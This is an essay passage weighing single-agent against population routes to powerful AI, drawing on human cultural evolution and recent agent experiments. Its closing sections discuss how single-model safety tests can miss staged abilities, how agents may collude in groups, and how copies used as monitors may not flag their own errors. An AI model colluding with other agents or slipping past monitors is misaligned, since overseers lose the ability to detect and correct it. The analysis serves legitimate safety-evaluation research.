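His stronger point is that an AI wouldn't share the limits of a human brain. He says that someone with a working artificial brain could make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. At that speed, a system could do 40 years of thinking in about a day and a half. Another commenter argued that people have to spread knowledge across many minds partly because they die, sleep, specialise and become less flexible with age, and that an AI without those limits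 might do inside one mind what people do across a civilisation.

If people pass on their knowledge mainly because they die, a system that doesn't die has less need to do so, which is a serious objection to treating human history as a guide. But a population would still have some advantages over a single system with a long life and a fast mind. A single searcher can settle on one approach too early, as the fully connected groups probably did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. A very capable AI could avoid this by pursuing several approaches separately and comparing the results, and it would then be doing its own copying, variation and selection.

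Some evidence suggests that one model can behave a little like a group. Evans and colleagues describe a study of two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, that write out their reasoning before they answer. On hard problems, this reasoning often resembled a conversation in which different voices raised objections and checked one another's claims. The researchers tested the effect of this pattern by strengthening it, and found that the models' accuracy depended partly on it. In related work, the reasoning of models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational.

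Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning is social. It also supports Yudkowsky's side, because the whole conversation took place inside one model. Such a conversation is cumulative only if the model keeps what it worked out and uses it next time.

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about timing. He expects that before any AI can improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one will have been able to do it in a month, and that people will be using such systems throughout the economy. Neither forecast depends on whether the powerful system is one agent or many. Christiano says his view allows for an AI that works alone, and Yudkowsky's earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses "agency" in place of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

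Other advantages of machines don't favour one agent over many either. *The Problem* argues that an AI with the full range of human mental abilities would be much faster than people and have much more working memory, and that people or the AI itself could redesign it quickly. If so, each copy of that AI would have the same advantages.

An AI might act alone, in the sense of having no partners, and still depend on what billions of people had already made. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* suggests that a very capable AI in the Stone Age would have had trouble taking over the world, because the tools and people around it could do so little. The same system would have far more to work with today.

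*Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) considers the extreme case of a probe that lands on an asteroid in a distant galaxy and has to build a civilisation there. Advice from home would take billions of years to arrive, so the probe must solve new problems by itself, even if others have already solved them elsewhere. The essay argues that minds inside a civilisation will rarely need such independence. If so, there may be little demand for a system that can do everything alone, even if somebody could build one.

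### Engineers can design learners directly

Another objection is that evolution is a poor guide to AI because it had no engineers. People invented, understood and programmed the best-known learning algorithms. When researchers let a program search for a better one, they usually write most of the code themselves and let the search fill in only a small part, such as the formula that measures how wrong an answer is. Each trial requires training a new learner, so the program can't try very many. If progress continues this way, engineers could design a powerful learner on purpose, without relying on a search like evolution.

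This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the long human sequence in which weaker minds accumulated culture. It is less clear that a finished system owes its abilities to its designers' understanding. A language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples came from training on an enormous amount of text. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but nobody programmed that ability.

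The engineers are also a population. They copy one another's methods, try changes and keep what scores well, sometimes before anyone can explain why it works. If they build a single powerful learner, it will be a product of cumulative culture, just as a kayak is. The objection therefore shows that AI systems might not need to form a population of their own, but the population of engineers remains part of the explanation.

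### How AI populations differ from human ones

A computer can copy an AI system exactly, including skills that nobody could put into words, whereas an apprentice bow-maker gets only what he can see, hear and try for himself. In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces the typical loss to zero, so even a tiny population could keep a very difficult skill.

But exact copying also removes the mistakes that sometimes turn out to be improvements, so variation has to come from somewhere else, such as different instructions or the random choices a language model makes as it writes. If two copies of a system learn different things, replacing one with the other erases what the replaced copy learned. To combine what they learned, the copies have to exchange programs, notes or training data, and a note can leave out something important no matter who wrote it.

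Identical copies also share blind spots, so adding a different model can help much more than adding copies. Suppose a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems out of 100, and no chance of solving the other 40. If a hundred copies try each problem once, they will solve nearly all of the 60, but even a million copies can't solve more than that. If a second model is equally good but has unrelated blind spots, 50 copies of each will solve about 80.

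Voting among copies has the same weakness. If eleven independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is right 92% of the time. Eleven copies that all make the same mistakes are still right 70% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answers look more convincing.

AI systems can also try things very quickly if a quick test exists. In the ten-part design discussed earlier, exactly one change to three parts is an improvement. The table shows how long it takes to reach a 50% chance of finding that change.

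| Kind of trial | Guessing blindly | Knowing which three parts must change |
|---|---|---|
| Program that takes a minute to test, one computer | 77 days | 15 hours |
| Experiment that takes a month, 100 laboratories | 92 years | 9 months |

A population of limited systems should do best at programming and mathematics, where trials are fast. It can search for a better program almost blindly and still finish within a few months. A capable individual reasoner should be most useful where trials are slow, as in medicine, where a treatment may take years to show whether it worked and copying can't shorten the wait. In slow sciences, a little understanding saves most of a century. The difference is larger when improvements build on one another, because a thousand laboratories can run a thousand experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it.

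The largest difference may be that language models start by learning from centuries of human writing. Evans and colleagues describe these models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". *Limits to Learning* describes imitation as copying what others have already figured out, and training on human text is largely imitation in this sense.

A language model is never an individual learner in the strict sense, because it doesn't learn without information from others. If one model someday does everything people can do, this won't show that individual learning was enough. In the comments on the Yudkowsky and Christiano exchange, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he expects AI to need social learning in practice, because this is how it can use the knowledge people have built up.

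This inheritance gives a population of language models far better starting guesses than pigeons or random circuits have, so the population needs fewer attempts. It also gives a single model the results of many human lifetimes, which reduces its need for a population. But models that learn from much the same text will tend to repeat the same errors, and they will lack whatever people never wrote down. An Inuit bowyer, for example, probably learned by touch how tightly to lash the sinew.

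### What present systems can tell us

Individual systems have become much stronger. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks that a system can complete half the time would take a skilled person. Citing this measure, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed less than three hours on software tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most its tasks can reliably measure.

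People have also begun to run such systems in groups. Evans and colleagues describe agents that create copies of themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. They also mention OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that keep running on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These show that agents can interact on a large scale, but they can do so without accumulating anything.

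Models have improved at the same time as people have started running more copies of them, so the success of current systems doesn't show which change matters more. A company that adopts a better model and starts running a thousand copies of it in the same month can't tell from its results how much each change contributed.

Experiments on particular systems suggest that individual capability and sharing both contribute. AlphaEvolve did better with a stronger language model, and the agents in the study by Colas and colleagues did better with better rules for sharing. But Pelleriti and colleagues found short lines of descent, which suggests that some apparent evolution is mostly a good model making many attempts.

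The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment came closest to separating the effect of the model from the effect of accumulated improvements, because the researchers ran three language models with both the original code and the evolved code. A fuller test would give a weak model and a strong one the same computing budget, once for isolated attempts and once with an archive to build on. If the weak model with an archive beat the strong one without it, that would be good evidence for the population route, at least on those tasks. The evidence would be stronger if the advantage also held on slow or unfamiliar problems, where success can't come mostly from testing many attempts.

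### What a test of one model can miss

Tomašev and colleagues observe that researchers have designed most safety methods for a single AI system. Developers test what a model can do, train it to behave well and add safeguards before they release it. Tests of a single model can miss abilities that appear only when systems build on one another's results.

Suppose a dangerous task has five stages, and a model completes each stage in one attempt out of ten. If it has to complete all five in a row, it succeeds once in 100,000 tries. A laboratory that ran the whole task 1,000 times would have about a 1% chance of seeing a success, and might reasonably conclude that the model couldn't do it. But a group of copies of the same model that can recognise and save a completed stage needs about ten attempts per stage, or 50 in total. A single copy with a notebook and enough time could do as well as the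 group, so a test should also allow a model to save its work and return to it.

Inherited tools can have a similar effect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the evolved code roughly tripled the number of programming tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved. Someone who had tested the model only with the original code would have badly underestimated what it could do a few months later without further training.

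Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that a group of agents regularly solves but no member can solve alone. They would also track the hardest tasks the most capable groups can manage, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable, closely connected clusters. A threshold may be hard to set because the group's ability could rise gradually. The group could also include people. If agents set the goals and hired people for narrow jobs, a test of the software alone would miss what those people contributed.

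Agents that behave well when tested alone may not behave well in a group. Even if each one follows its instructions, they may collude or fail to coordinate, and it can be hard to work out which one was responsible. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. It adds that the gap would remain even if one AI reached general capability alone, because that AI would still deal with other agents, institutions and people.

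Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection, including markets with rules for how agents may interact, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They want the layers to fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. This would be difficult if copies of the same model did both the work and the monitoring, since a copy might not flag a mistake that it would have made itself.

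Tomašev and colleagues warn that a group's abilities could jump when somebody introduces a better system for dividing up tasks and choosing tools. None of the models would have changed, so a laboratory that tests models only before release would have no reason to test them again.
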